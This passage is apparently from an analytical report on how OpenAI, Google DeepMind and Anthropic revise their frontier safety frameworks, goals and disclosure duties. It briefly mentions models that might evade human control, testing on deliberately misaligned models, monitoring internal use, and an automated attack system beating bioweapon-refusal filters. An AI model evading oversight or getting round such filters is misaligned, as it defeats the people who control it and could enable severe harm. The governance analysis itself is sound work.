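In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Flynn and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm.

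Google DeepMind (2026) has also shown one way to test for manipulation before release. In experiments it described in March, researchers recorded participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned them to explicit steering by an AI, non-explicit steering by an AI, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and looked at behaviour. An experiment like this can show whether one model steers people more effectively than another, though it can't reproduce a year with an AI companion.

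Google DeepMind and OpenAI hold similar views of the risk but drew different conclusions about whether to track it. Google DeepMind argues against very costly security for a manipulative model because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion altogether, and one reason it gave was the need for social solutions. The decision to track the risk therefore seems to have depended on each company's priorities as well as on the facts.

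In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It set one for weapons and one for models that might evade human control, but none for manipulation, although it may add more levels later. Even a tracked level for manipulation might not cover the "I missed you" messages, because Google DeepMind defines manipulation risk as misuse.

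The same version merged misalignment, the risk of a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, with the risk from automated AI research. The company logged the merger without giving a reason. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from a member of GovAI's staff, presumes that the two risks involve similar threats and need similar safeguards. The framework still covers misalignment, which now has a defined level and a process for accepting the remaining risk. According to the commentary, this was the only version without a press release, although the company added a short note to its announcement from the previous September.

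### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic comes closest to keeping a public register. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists safety goals with target dates and includes a log of changes, and its *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording. The table covers February to 24 November 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Changes | Outcome | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects began, with new deadlines of 15 May and 30 September. On 5 May Anthropic moved the first deadline to 30 September. | Completed 30 September | The delay let staff work on broader security improvements first. |
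| Analyse data-retention rules | 1 April 2026 | Staff finished the report on 29 March. On 5 May Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal. | Completed | Other internal processes would keep the work moving. |
| Write a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Two new policy goals replaced it on 19 October. | Completed by 8 July | Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework fulfilled it. |
| Find weaknesses better than outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October | An automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. |
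| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic reworded a publication deadline on 10 July. | Retired 19 October | One check found nothing new, and Anthropic wants to rethink its alignment goals. |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Anthropic added data-centre and platform security on 19 October. | Open | These areas matter more as it builds its own data centres. |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None logged | Open | |
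| Monitor all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | None logged | Open | |
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New on 19 October | Open | Independent evaluators need deeper access. |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New on 19 October | Open | Speed itself could become an important risk. |

The log even records the correction of a mistyped date. Readers can see what Anthropic promised, when it changed the promise and why. NASA's staff could learn less from the closed entries on the O-rings.

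However, the goals marked "completed" had quite different results. For the goal on finding weaknesses, Anthropic set a test in advance. Its automated system attacked three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons, using eight questions from the company's bug bounty program. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic judged the result itself, but published enough detail for critics to dispute its judgment.

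Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" its goals for the moonshot projects, but it gave physical security controls less attention than planned, in favour of other work. It disclosed this in the log, but a reader who looks only at the status line would miss it.

The data-retention goal matters most for value-laden concerns because it involves the conflict between privacy and monitoring for misuse. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which protects their information but makes misuse harder to detect. In the goal's opening summary, the company said it would write an internal analysis and set new goals based on it, but the details also allowed it to announce that it would set none. It made that announcement within the six weeks it had promised, so by its own rules it closed the goal properly. It also began a major project on the subject and promised to publish its thinking. But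 the work no longer has a public deadline, and outsiders can't read the analysis to see how the company weighed privacy.

### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution describes what kind of entity Anthropic wants its model to be and the principles it hopes the model will follow. Almost everything in it is a value judgement. The roadmap goal was to keep the public version up to date, check training data against it, and assess the model's behaviour, partly through interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Anthropic also promised to test its assessment methods thoroughly, probably on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

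Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date and reported that it had done most of this. It had tested its methods on misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and a recent repeat of the check flagged nothing.

A check may find nothing new because the data is fine or because the check is insensitive. Anthropic designed this check to look for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude itself could detect, so it would miss any that Claude can't recognize. As with the 3,000 cancelled requests in the data-leak test, finding nothing in 3,000 training examples would put the rate of bad ones below about one in 1,000, but only if the check catches every violation. If it catches a tenth of them, the limit rises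 to about one in 100. Anthropic could test the check's sensitivity by planting known violations and counting how many it finds. It may have done so, but it didn't mention this among its reasons.

Until July, Anthropic promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Since then the 90 days have run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If the company changed the Constitution on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 June, it would have until the end of August to publish the change, instead of until the start of April. Anthropic called this a clarification. It is defensible, because a new text affects nobody until a model trained on it is deployed, but it gives outsiders less time to object.

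No alignment goal had replaced this one by 24 November. Anthropic kept the 90-day promise as a minimum and said it would publish more about its thinking. Its goal of monitoring all critical development work is partly meant to ensure adherence to the Constitution. But the roadmap still lists alignment as one of four areas where the company must improve quickly, and it is now the only one without a dated goal. Anthropic still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by the time its systems can automate research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

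### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

When it announced the change, Anthropic argued that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It added that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

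Anthropic's records support the point about tests. Two weeks before the change, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. If crossing a threshold means halting the company's main work, everyone who makes that judgement has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it, and the company will find it harder to admit that it is unsure. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, defended the new policy partly because the old one put pressure on such judgements.

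Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment causing alarm. NASA's experience with the O-rings makes this a serious worry. The argument about competitors also has a weakness, because Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to pause is easy to keep until rivals are moving fast, so dropping it then removes most of its value.

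In April, after readers asked for clearer language, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The old policy had gone further and included a duty to pause. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer, which shows that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily. But it doesn't settle whether permission to pause is enough, because OpenAI had just had a serious incident and its own framework contained a rule about halting development.

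Part of the concern has moved into Anthropic's policy work. By 15 January 2027, the company intends either to publish options for governments to control the pace of AI development or to explain why it decided not to. Any such proposal would not bind anyone unless a government adopted it.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would "evolve" its *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI wanted to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and to involve outside organisations. The announcement followed the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for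 cyberattacks.

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, while the 2025 edition was still in force. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company set out the safeguards it required in the same post. OpenAI may well have followed the substance of its rule this way, but readers now have to look outside the framework to find out what "Critical" requires.

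On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post on containing models during research, monitoring their internal use and protecting the public after release. It doesn't appear to have published a new edition of the framework by early December, and it had not announced a date for one.

It is also unclear who is responsible for this work. In 2023 OpenAI assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to maintain the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but the company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI could use a rewrite of the framework to define levels for persuasion again, but it didn't mention persuasion in the August announcement.

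### Which changes were quiet

| Change | What happened to the concern | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes persuasion | Transferred to usage rules and investigations; partly back since 2026 | Change log, with a general reason |
| Google DeepMind combines two risk domains | Merged and still visible | Version log, without a reason |
| Anthropic reaches its bug-hunting goal | Resolved, by its own test | Log, with results |
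| Anthropic sets no new data-retention goal | Transferred to internal work | Log, with a reason |
| Anthropic ends the Constitution goal | Retired, with one duty kept | Log, with reasons and the old wording |
| Anthropic ends its duty to pause | Dropped as a duty; the freedom to pause remains | Reasons in a separate post |
| OpenAI plans a new framework | Open | Announcement, without a date |

All of these changes were public. Google DeepMind's merger was probably the quietest, because outsiders had to guess the reason. The end of Anthropic's pause commitment was widely publicized, but it is easy to miss in the company's own history of the policy. Anthropic describes version 3.0 there as a comprehensive rewrite, names the roadmaps and Risk Reports it introduced, and links to the reasoning, but doesn't mention the pause. It provides marked-up comparisons for four smaller revisions but not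 for this one. A marked-up comparison of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a list of deleted commitments would have been more useful.

Only one concern in the table was clearly resolved by a company, and it was technical with a countable result. The concerns that depend most on values (persuasion, data retention and the Constitution) all moved or lost their public goal. This resembles the invented audit, but seven changes at three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

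The public record is also uneven. Anthropic has the most rows in the table largely because it logs the most, and a company that published nothing would have no rows. Outsiders also can't see the companies' internal registers. OpenAI, for example, may have a named person who reviews persuasion every month. Anthropic shares its unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees, its board and its outside trustees, who may know much more about why it retired the alignment goal.

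In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests would be worse. Even with that explanation, the change could be a sensible lesson from experience or the start of a decline in standards. Because the company gave a date and a reason, critics can at least check whether the later tests were better.

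### What companies must publish when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the EU code, every update needs a version number, a date, and a changelog describing how and why the company changed the framework. The company must give the EU's AI Office access to the update within five business days. The code requires only a summary for the public, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

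OpenAI combines the two sets of rules. It promises to present material updates of the *Frontier Governance Framework* to board-level bodies and to publish the changes, with justifications, within 30 days. If OpenAI removed harmful manipulation from that document, it would have to explain why, which gives the category better protection than persuasion had in 2025. The explanation might still be short, since neither set of rules requires convincing reasons.

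The promise covers only that document. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under Californian law, but its announcement describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI could apparently rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* without triggering the 30-day rule, as long as the *Frontier Governance Framework* stayed accurate. Google DeepMind has kept a single framework, a choice that *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes.

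These duties also cover only catastrophic or systemic risk. A company could drop a fairness test from its system cards, stop assessing its models' welfare, or delete a rule about emotional reliance from its usage policies, and neither the Californian act nor the EU code would normally require it to say so. Under the same rules, the assistant's company could let entry 14 on emotional dependence lapse on 31 January, and perhaps only the psychologist would notice.
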